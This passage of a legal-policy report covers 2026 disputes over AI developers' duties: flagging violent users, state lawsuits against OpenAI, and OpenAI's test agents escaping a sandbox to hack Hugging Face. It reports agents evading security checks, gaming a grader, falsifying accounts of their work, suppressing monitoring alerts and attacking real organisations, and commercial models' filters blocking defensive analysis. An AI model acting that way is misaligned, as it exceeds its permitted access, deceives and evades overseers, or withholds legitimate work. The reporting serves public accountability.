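The software flags 900 of the 1,000 people planning violence, but it also flags about a million people who are writing thrillers, venting or asking about the news. Only about 1 in 1,100 of the people flagged is planning violence. If the developer reported every flag to the police, officers would soon stop reading the reports.

So the developer has employees review the flags. At ten minutes each, a million flags take about 167,000 hours, or about 93 full-time reviewers, which a large developer can afford. Choosing the standard reviewers should apply is harder. The table assumes that a strict standard catches half as many planners as a loose one but produces a tenth as many false alarms.

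| | Loose standard: the user seems dangerous | Strict standard: the threat is imminent and credible |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged planners reported | 80% | 40% |
| Share of flagged harmless users reported | 1% | 0.1% |
| Planners reported to police | 720 | 360 |
| Harmless users reported to police | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that a report concerns a real plan | 7% | 26% |
| Planners missed, including 100 the software missed | 280 | 640 |

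With the loose standard, the police hear about 360 more planners and 9,000 more harmless people, or 25 harmless people for each planner. If they stop one in ten of the extra planners, they prevent 36 attacks and receive 250 needless reports for each attack prevented. Many people would accept that if the attacks were school shootings, but they might not if most of the plans were for bar fights.

The result also depends heavily on how rare real plans are. If there were 100 planners instead of 1,000 and the error rates stayed the same, only about 1 in 140 reports under the loose standard would concern a real plan.

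A needless report can send armed officers to the home of someone in a mental health crisis and leave that person with a police record. Under either standard, employees would also read the private conversations of a million harmless people each year. Some users would respond by hiding their thoughts or switching to a model that nobody monitors, as Van Rootselaar said she would do for other reasons. People planning violence would then be harder to find, and people in distress might not ask for help.

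These drawbacks are a good argument against a law that would make developers report every automated flag, but a weaker argument for OpenAI's decision in June 2025. By then, the software had flagged Van Rootselaar's account and about a dozen employees had thought it serious enough to debate. To judge the decision fairly, a court would need to know how many other accounts reached the same point that year and how many of those users went on to hurt someone. Reporting twenty such accounts would have caused few problems, but OpenAI's caution would be easier to defend if there were 20,000.

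American law leaves companies much of the choice about whether to warn the police. The Stored Communications Act lets communications providers give the authorities a user's messages in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, but does not require them to. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act covers ChatGPT. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the shooting shows the risk of letting companies decide whether to report violent threats.

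### Florida, British Columbia and eight more states sue

Most government lawsuits against OpenAI concern what it told the public as well as what it failed to tell the police. Florida was the first state to file one, on 1 June 2026. Besides the FSU shooting, Florida blames ChatGPT for suicides, dangerous medical advice and children's dependence on the chatbot. The state also lists other killings. For example, it alleges that ChatGPT told Stein-Erik Soelberg he was not crazy to suspect his mother of poisoning him, before he killed her and himself in 2025. It also says a man accused of killing two University of South Florida students in 2026 had asked ChatGPT how to dispose of bodies.

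These are allegations, and many come from news reports or private lawsuits, not from Florida's own investigation. They also vary in strength. A chatbot may help cause a killing by endorsing a delusion, but it cannot have caused a death by answering a question about the body afterward.

Florida mainly claims that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while knowing it was not. The state also pleads negligence, public nuisance and product liability. It wants civil penalties, damages, a court order and the surrender of profits, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). It also wants to stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without a parent's consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

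British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the province's central allegation that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". The province alleges that OpenAI was negligent in failing to alert the police and that it advertised protections that were "inadequate and unenforced". The province would spend any money it wins on the community, including on a new school to replace the one where the shooting happened.

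OpenAI expressed sympathy and said it was committed to working with governments and the police. It had already asked the court to dismiss the victims' lawsuits, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. It pointed to the role of the province's police, schools, mental health treatment and gun regulation, which suggests that it might blame some of them at a trial. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, responded that OpenAI had made its decision in the United States. Eby has blamed OpenAI for some of the litigation because it walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

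In October eight more states sued OpenAI within a week. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate cases in their own courts on 14 October, and Iowa also sued, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia, and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others. Arizona also alleges that it encouraged teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling their parents. The states also cite OpenAI's agents, which had hacked other companies, and Idaho sees "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

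The legal claims are narrower than that language. All eight states rely on consumer protection law and argue that OpenAI misled people about how well it tests ChatGPT. Such a claim does not require a state to prove that OpenAI owed a duty to a shooter's victims. After the first Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, OpenAI wrote that it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. If a state found cases in which OpenAI had seen such a risk and not notified the police, it could use that statement as evidence of deception, whatever the courts decide about *Tarasoff*. California's lawsuit in November, by contrast, is mainly about the agents.

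OpenAI replied to the eight states that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It introduced a version for teenagers in August, after most or all of the events in the complaints. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for children, said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended. OpenAI said of the agents that it was reviewing its "misaligned models" and had found nothing close to the July attack on Hugging Face.

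In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over children's use of Facebook and Instagram, and promised stronger safety measures. It settled during a trial, before a final ruling on the law. A similar settlement between the states and OpenAI could set rules for reporting violent users before any appeals court decides whether a developer has to warn the police.

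## OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face and the reporting laws do not reach it, July to September 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that an AI agent system acting on its own had broken into part of its infrastructure. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but did not know whose model had carried them out. It first tried to analyse the records with leading commercial models, but their safety filters did not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the work, so it used a Chinese open model instead.

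Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters off, in an environment that should have had no internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to the test.

OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was when OpenAI realised both companies were investigating the same attack.

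The first account left out many details, and other AI executives pressed for more information. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July, saying the company was still investigating, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date.

### An outside investigation on OpenAI's terms

At the end of July OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

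Their access was unusually good in some ways. They read, mostly with the help of AI, about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI at first gave them only about 285 records, which it had selected, but provided a much fuller set after they pointed out the gaps. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

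But the inquiry covered only the agents' behaviour, and only between 26 June and 13 July, dates OpenAI had set. The investigators agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they noted a removal.

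The investigators could not run the main model involved. They relied on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to get through the records, but it had also taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also acknowledged a conflict of interest, because a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. This affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions.

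Their findings, together with OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), changed the first account in several ways.

| | OpenAI's account of 21 July | The reports of 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model | About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model never meant for release, and about 5% on Sol |
| Number of agents | Not given | About 1,200 communicated without permission, and about 700 of them joined the attack |
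| Main motive | To find the test's answers | To learn how the automated grader worked, so as to fool it (METR's finding) |
| Earlier warnings | None mentioned | In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |

The agents' motives are less certain than the numbers. The investigators had AI models classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The models labelled about 60 as mainly trying to understand the grader and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' work. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely. In its own August account, however, OpenAI described looking up solutions online as "a primary driver".

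The attack was pointless even as a way to cheat, because many agents already had answers that OpenAI's grader would have accepted. They wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had got those answers. The agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. The investigators found only between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

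The warnings in May are more informative about the company than about its agents. In early July, the agents' activity also caused an outage inside OpenAI. The security team fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and testing resumed. OpenAI says the leaders handling that outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. It also concedes that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

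These admissions are probably true, because OpenAI had little reason to invent facts that embarrassed it, but they may be incomplete. An OpenAI representative told California legislators that, with outside advisers involved, the company was not marking its own homework. This was fair of the work on the agents' behaviour, but METR's terms did not let it check what OpenAI's managers knew and when.

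### Whether SB 53 required a report

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident to the attack. Three of the four kinds of incident in that definition require actual harm. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the financial damage was limited, so those three do not apply.

The fourth kind, deception of the developer, requires no injury. The model must use deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a "materially increased catastrophic risk".

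Arnold and Llerena thought the first element was arguable. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But they might simply have used every means available to finish a task, and in July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they did.

METR's evidence, which came a month later, makes deception much easier to show. Agents often reasoned about how to evade automated security checks, including OpenAI's. In about 7% of the records, agents had falsified part of their account of what they had done. OpenAI could reply that these were small experiments aimed at an imagined grader and that the agents seldom thought about fooling people. But the statute refers to the developer's "controls or monitoring", and much of a developer's monitoring is automated. If only deceiving a human counted, the provision would not cover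 deception of the systems that developers rely on most.

The second element depends on what the test was for. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability on set tasks in a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena conclude that it had not designed the test to bring out deception or an attack on a real company, so the exclusion probably does not apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exclusion more broadly, saying the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

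Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the law's wording better, because the law excludes only tests "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's reading would also exempt most of what unreleased models do, because developers spend much of their time with those models testing them. The narrower exclusion is sensible because a researcher who designs a test to see whether a model will lie should not have to notify the state each time it does.

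The third element is the hardest to satisfy. Better hacking ability increases the damage an AI model could do, but so do most improvements in AI. Arnold and Llerena also consider this incident a long way from mass casualties or $1 billion in losses. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, however, reported that AI safety experts took the attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, and OpenAI later called the attack a "warning shot" about loss of control. The statute does not define "materially" or set a baseline for measuring the increase in risk, so a company can defend either the view that the incident meets this element or the view that it does not.

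The 15-day deadline makes this uncertainty worse. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, a report would have been due by 4 August, but the best public evidence on deception did not appear until 26 August. OpenAI had the records throughout but was still working out what they contained. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a company to report only after it has established deception and increased risk, which is the kind of information reporting is meant to produce.

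OpenAI probably did not have to report the attack, but the question is less clear-cut than it looked in July. If the state had challenged the company's silence, the outcome would have depended on the third element. New York and Illinois use the same four descriptions, so the answer would have been no clearer under their laws, even if they had been in force.

### The August hearing

On 10 August, two California State Assembly committees held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity that they had scheduled before the attack became public. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told them the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The office, which receives SB 53 reports, later said that the law does not require companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

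Snow's answer seems too confident for a statement made sixteen days before the August reports. At the same hearing, OpenAI's representative, John Lindsay, declined to classify the incident legally until the company finished its investigation. Others also seem to have overlooked the fourth kind of incident. The committees' background paper, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes the duty as covering only death, bodily injury and damage above $1 billion, and does not mention deception.

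Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the companies that SB 53 left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn about a serious cyberattack. In CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), a transcript of the hearing, she says that a loss of control counts under the law only if it could foreseeably kill or seriously injure 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. She merges two parts of the law here, because a loss of control that injures one person is reportable. Her complaint still holds for the Hugging Face attack because it injured nobody. She also said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

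Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes his vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill would have required a safety plan before training began and yearly outside audits from 2026, which might have exposed weak containment earlier. It is much harder to know whether the bill would have prevented the attack, because OpenAI already had a closed test environment and the agents found previously unknown flaws in it.

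### Whether the European duty applied

The European Union's duty to report serious incidents depends on the harm done, not on deception or a risk of catastrophe. OpenAI signed the voluntary Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. If that deadline applied to the attack, the report was due around 25 July.

The first reason to doubt that the duty applied is that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI says it never planned to release. The duty would therefore probably depend on the 5% that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, and OpenAI had switched off some of Sol's public safeguards for the test.

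It is also uncertain whether the harm meets the Act's definition. The agents copied some private data and harvested credentials, which a regulator might call serious harm to property, or a breach of data protection rights if the agents had reached personal data. But Lindsay told the hearing that OpenAI had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data. The Code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches supports the case for reporting, because it shows that the drafters expected companies to report some attacks that injured no one, but the Code is voluntary and cannot widen the Act's definition.

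So a report was more likely to be required in Europe than in California, though far from certain. The European Commission could not have fined OpenAI for failing to report in July, since the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. No public source seems to show whether OpenAI sent a report. If it did, the report went to the AI Office and not to the public.

### Anthropic and Meta disclose their own incidents

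OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check 141,000 of its own test logs. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, explained the cases at the August hearing. An outside company running the tests had left them connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, and the three organisations had names very similar to those of the invented targets.

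Claude did not break out of anything, so these cases are less alarming than OpenAI's as evidence of what agents will do to escape. The difference matters less to the organisations affected. Anthropic stopped the testing, notified them and asked an outside group to review what had happened.

Guru also told legislators that one of the models involved was not a frontier model. SB 53 would not have covered that model's actions, however much damage they caused, because its reporting duty applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. She suggested that legislators reconsider the threshold.

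Meta made a similar disclosure within days. Mission Local later described a Reuters report linking OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed. SB 53 did not cover these incidents either.

The public's knowledge of these incidents depended heavily on luck. Hugging Face had good detection and chose to publish. OpenAI then came forward, which prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. In the German case, the company told the public nothing for months. When KQED asked in July how often models had gone rogue at companies that chose not to disclose it, nobody in Sacramento or Washington could answer. California law may require a hacked company to disclose a data breach, but it did not require the developer whose model did the hacking to tell the public.

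### Proposals to widen reporting

The simplest proposal is to require reports before anyone is hurt. Arnold and Llerena would require a report of every model theft and every loss of control, and of other events that could change the government's view of the risks, such as an unexpected ability in hacking or biology, or the failure of an important safeguard. New York's original RAISE bill had a similar requirement. The Hugging Face attack would have had a good chance of meeting the bill's test for a model that acts without a user's request.

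Second, Arnold and Llerena want more information about unreleased models, and they want states to share it with federal officials, who have more expertise in national security. Developers are usually the first to use their most capable models, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions. Under SB 53, the public learns little about a model before its release, and the summaries of internal risks that large developers send to the state are confidential.

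Reports would also need to contain more than the few lines SB 53 requires. Arnold and Llerena list questions that a useful report would answer, including how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had, whether there had been earlier incidents, and how quickly the company detected the breach and told those affected. In the August reports, METR described the instructions, and OpenAI gave a timeline and admitted that there had been earlier warnings. The public still had only OpenAI's word on whether the test environment had been adequately secured.

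The last proposal is to create powers to investigate serious incidents. Arnold and Llerena would let agencies demand further information after one and adjust the reporting rules as the technology changes. According to The Decoder, METR proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and open the worst to investigation, ideally by independent researchers. METR's own inquiry is a good argument for legal powers, because OpenAI set the dates and METR could investigate only the questions OpenAI had agreed to.

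The day after OpenAI's announcement, Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents. A draft bipartisan bill in Congress would have required developers to disclose the risks of leading models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026).

Wider duties mean more reports, and writing them can take engineers away from containing an attack. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice at first and a full account once the danger has passed, with less urgent events going into periodic reports. A state office could probably handle a short notice for each of the 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI later disclosed to California, but a rule that covered every instance of a model cheating on a test might overwhelm it.

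A detailed report could reveal trade secrets or describe a software flaw that other attackers could use before anyone fixes it. These risks are a good reason to delay publication and limit who sees the details, but not to keep the information from the government altogether, particularly when other companies' systems may have the same flaw.

The most serious of the three objections is that a cautious company may **search less for problems** if finding one means having to report it and perhaps being sued. Anthropic found its three cases because it chose to search its logs. Arnold and Llerena acknowledge this danger and recommend minimum standards for risk assessments, so that companies cannot avoid reporting by doing weak ones. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports.

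Anonymity would work badly for an event like the Hugging Face attack, since anyone reading about it would recognise the company. A duty to monitor is a better answer, because a developer that has to monitor its agents cannot escape the reporting rule by failing to notice what they do. The duty would still need inspections, or another way for outsiders to find out that a developer had stopped monitoring.

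### OpenAI asks for a stronger SB 53

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to add such a duty to SB 53, requiring developers to monitor frontier models during training and testing for potentially serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI defined these as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The company also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

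A year earlier, OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, and it backed the law only after Governor Newsom signed it. In a 2025 letter to Newsom, the company warned about compliance costs: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) points out in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that critics could now make the same argument against OpenAI's own request for more regulation.

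One of them is Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, a company that makes systems for controlling AI. He argues that expensive monitoring could become a "moat" that protects established developers from new competitors. Pranav Dixit of *Business Insider* suggested that OpenAI could also benefit by advertising how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then taking credit for slowing them down. The request also came while California's attorney general was investigating OpenAI.

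The more generous reading is that OpenAI had learned from the attack. Its agents had attacked a real company while the main model involved was still far from release, and the law OpenAI was asking to change had not clearly required a report. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group that often criticises OpenAI, found OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53 "a little funny" but welcomed the proposal. He said the idea that a model could be dangerous before release was still new to policymakers, so it helped for them to hear it from OpenAI. Kimura accepts that the new rules might be both good for OpenAI and necessary.

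The moat argument is weaker for SB 53 than for most regulation, because few start-ups can afford to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and most of the law's existing duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue. The argument would become stronger if legislators lowered either threshold, and Guru suggested they might need to lower the compute threshold.

The definition in OpenAI's request covers the attack that had embarrassed the company in public, but leaves out some of what happened inside the company.

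| Event in 2026 | SB 53 | OpenAI's definition of a serious incident | Arnold and Llerena's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Probably not reportable | Covered | Reportable |
| The agents then take over part of OpenAI's own research systems | Probably not reportable | Apparently not covered, as no third party was involved | Reportable |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | Not reportable | Covered, except for the model below the frontier threshold | Probably reportable |
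| OpenAI's agents exchange forbidden messages in May | Probably not reportable | Apparently not covered | Perhaps reportable, as a failed safeguard |

The events in the second and fourth rows were the ones that could have warned OpenAI, or a regulator, about what its agents might do to someone else. The proposal's separate cybersecurity requirements might have made those events less likely. But a monitoring rule that counts only threats to third parties would have given the state no clear right to be told about them. The public descriptions of the request also concern monitoring more than reporting, and do not mention giving any agency new powers to investigate.

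OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, and *Politico* reported that it might be too late. No amendment to SB 53 appears to have passed before the session ended. When Mission Local asked Newsom's office in September about the law's failure to cover the attack, his spokesperson said SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Any update must now wait for another session. The attorney general's investigation can proceed under older laws that do not depend on whether the attack was reportable.

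## California sues OpenAI and the White House secures promises of audits, September to December 2026

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. He subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The same week, President Donald Trump announced that six developers had promised to hire outside auditors. On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco, asking a judge to order the kind of safety changes that the White House had left to the companies.

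### What California alleges

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment they could escape from, without the safeguards it builds into its public models. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that it could not contain the models.

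OpenAI's own account of the attack supports part of this. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy coalition critical of OpenAI's move away from nonprofit control, highlighted the relevant dates. On 27 June, about two weeks before the attack ended, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed testing on 7 July after a repair. OpenAI also acknowledged that its software for monitoring models' reasoning did not run on these tests. These facts will probably help the state more than its broader complaint about a culture that put growth before safety, because they concern what staff knew and when.

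Besides the attack on Hugging Face, the state describes attacks on databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases that held health information. On 30 September OpenAI said it had notified 100 outside organisations (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In some cases the models had got past an organisation's security controls, and in others they may have made an online service less available.

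The state also relies on the 80 or more losses of control that it says OpenAI admitted to. That number is hard to judge without a definition of "loss of control", which could mean hundreds of agents attacking a company for two days or a single agent opening a website it should have left alone. The number also doesn't show how often this happened, because it leaves out how many tests OpenAI ran. Anthropic found only three cases of unauthorised access in its own logs, but nobody can fairly compare the two companies until they count the same thing.

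### The subpoenas and OpenAI's answer

Bonta's lawyers say OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation by handing over mostly public material and refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about.

OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. It said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. In the statement that Smalley and Boone quote, OpenAI did not dispute the figure of 80 or the description of what it had handed over. The independent report did not assess the company's safeguards.

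OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons for withholding documents, such as unfixed software flaws or advice from its lawyers. Bonta also sued less than seven weeks after announcing the subpoena, which is a short time to search the records of thousands of agents. He could have asked a court to enforce the subpoena first. The lawsuit moved the dispute into discovery, where a judge can decide which refusals are justified.

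### Unfair competition

California's first legal ground is its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state needs to prove only one of the three.

A practice is **unlawful** if it breaks some other law. One candidate is California's computer crime statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that a class action over the Hugging Face attack already relies on it. But much of the statute covers people who knowingly enter a computer system without permission, and OpenAI will argue that no person did so knowingly. AB 316 stops companies from blaming an AI system's autonomy, but it doesn't establish that anyone knew.

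Courts have used several tests to decide whether a practice is **unfair**. A common one weighs the harm to the public against the usefulness of what the company did.

A practice is **fraudulent** under this law if it is likely to deceive the public. The state does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone relied on its statements and lost money. This is probably the easiest claim for California to prove. Its lawyers can compare OpenAI's assurances about robust monitoring with its admission that a key monitor was not running. OpenAI can answer that general assurances of care are not factual promises about every test, and that it had warned the public about AI cyberattacks for years. The state concedes that OpenAI gave those warnings, but readers could not have learned from a warning about AI in general that OpenAI's own test environment was insecure.

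Bonta wants a court order barring further violations, repayment to people and organisations that lost money, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. He also wants OpenAI to give up the profits from the practices he challenges. A California law in force since 2024 lets the attorney general seek these profits, which private plaintiffs usually cannot get under the Unfair Competition Law.

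The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. The state named two defendants, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group. If each of 80 losses of control is one violation, the maximum of $2,500 per violation for each defendant comes to $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. Courts can instead count misleading communications. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. If a judge found that OpenAI had sent a million misleading messages to Californians, the penalty at that rate would be $1.25 billion.

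### Public nuisance

For the second ground, the state has to show that OpenAI was a substantial cause of an interference with a right that the public shares, and that the interference affected a considerable number of people. The interference must be substantial, and it must be unreasonable, meaning that the harm outweighs the value of the conduct. If the state succeeds, the court can order "abatement", which means removing the nuisance, often at the defendant's expense.

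Governments have tried this claim against several industries, with mixed results.

| Case | Result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| States against tobacco companies, 1994 to 1998 | Settlement with 46 states, worth about $206 billion over 25 years | Bargaining; courts hardly tested the nuisance claims |
| Rhode Island against lead paint makers, 2008 | The companies won on appeal | They no longer controlled the paint when it poisoned children, and the court saw no injury to a public right |
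| California cities and counties against lead paint makers, 2017 | Three companies lost on appeal and later settled for $305 million | They had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing the danger |
| Oklahoma against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, 2021 | The company won on appeal and escaped a $465 million judgment | The court refused to apply nuisance law to the sale of a lawful product |
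| San Francisco against Walgreens over opioids, 2022 | Walgreens lost and later settled | Its pharmacies had filled suspicious prescriptions without proper checks |

The governments that lost had trouble showing control, since a paint company can do little about paint it sold decades earlier. OpenAI was running the agents itself, for its own purposes, and could have stopped the test. In that respect it is more like a factory with a leaking tank than a paint maker, so the objection that defeated Oklahoma is much weaker here. The California lead paint ruling also helps Bonta because it came from a court in his own state and depended on what the companies knew.

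The public right is harder to establish. Hugging Face is a private company, and its stolen credentials are a private loss. OpenAI can argue that even a hundred such losses are separate private injuries, much as the paint companies argued about individual homes. California's best reply is that many people depend on the targets, which included shared code and government websites. California's appeals court has refused to revive school districts' nuisance claims against social media companies, though those claims concerned a product's effects on its users.

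Much of Bonta's case concerns possible future harm. The state fears that agents will interfere with power grids, emergency services, hospitals and financial institutions (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). None of the attacks listed in the complaint's introduction shut down anything of that kind.

Nuisance law sometimes covers a danger before it injures anyone. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law that courts often follow, gives the example of storing explosives in the middle of a city. But fear alone is usually not enough. In 1994 a California appeals court rejected a private nuisance claim by property owners who feared an explosion at an airport's fuel tanks.

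OpenAI's tests fall somewhere between these examples. Its agents have already escaped and broken into other people's systems, so the danger is not just hypothetical. But stealing credentials is far from causing a power grid to fail, and a judge may hesitate to condemn a whole research programme for a disaster that has not happened. The nuisance claim seems strong enough to argue, but weaker than the deception claim. It would be strongest if the state relied only on the repeated break-ins.

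OpenAI will also say that it has fixed the problem and there is nothing left to abate, but its own later reports make that difficult to argue. As Boone notes, the company disclosed in early October that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

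Even if California won completely, the judge would find it hard to write an order, because nobody can yet specify a test environment that a very capable model certainly can't escape. Removing lead paint, by contrast, is a known procedure with a known cost. The order might have to require monitoring, outside inspection and prompt notice to victims, and the judge would need to revise it as models improve. The case could also end as the tobacco lawsuits did, with the threat of an unpredictable verdict leading to a negotiated set of rules.

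### Why Bonta relied on general law

SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack, and its ban on misleading statements is too narrow to cover everything OpenAI said about its testing. The older laws have no threshold for computing power or revenue, and they let a judge order a company to change what it does. Bonta had already issued two legal advisories in 2025 on how existing law applies to AI, according to the California Attorney General's Office. He compared OpenAI's models to cars and toys, which nobody may "build or test" without proper safeguards if they can hurt people.

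The drawback is that a developer cannot look up in advance what counts as a proper safeguard. A court decides with hindsight, and a different court may decide differently. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it is unclear which laws apply. That uncertainty could make companies more careful, but it could also lead them to put less in writing.

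### The 2025 restructuring agreement

Bonta already had a contract with OpenAI about safety. In October 2025 he agreed not to object to the company's restructuring in return for promises set out in the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models, and can require precautions or stop a release. Senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every three months.

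The agreement is not among the legal grounds listed on the complaint's first page. It also did not prevent Bonta from suing, because both sides had kept their rights in any other litigation.

It could still matter as evidence. If discovery showed that managers resumed testing on 7 July to meet a commercial deadline, the state could argue that OpenAI had broken its promise to put the mission first. Disputes under the agreement go to the San Francisco Superior Court, where Bonta filed the current case. To win on this point, he would need to know whether the directors knew about the tests and, if they did, why they acted as they did. Not For Private Gain found no public information about whether OpenAI had told the safety committee of the earlier escapes. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay to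 a model's release. The committee therefore has some influence over releases, but the Hugging Face attack happened during testing, well before any release.

Some groups had wanted Bonta to use the agreement sooner. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) records that more than 50 organisations asked him in May, two months before the attack, to reopen it because of evidence from the Musk trial. The attack strengthened their case, but the new lawsuit leaves open whether to reopen the agreement and avoids a fight over OpenAI's whole corporate structure.

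### The White House accord

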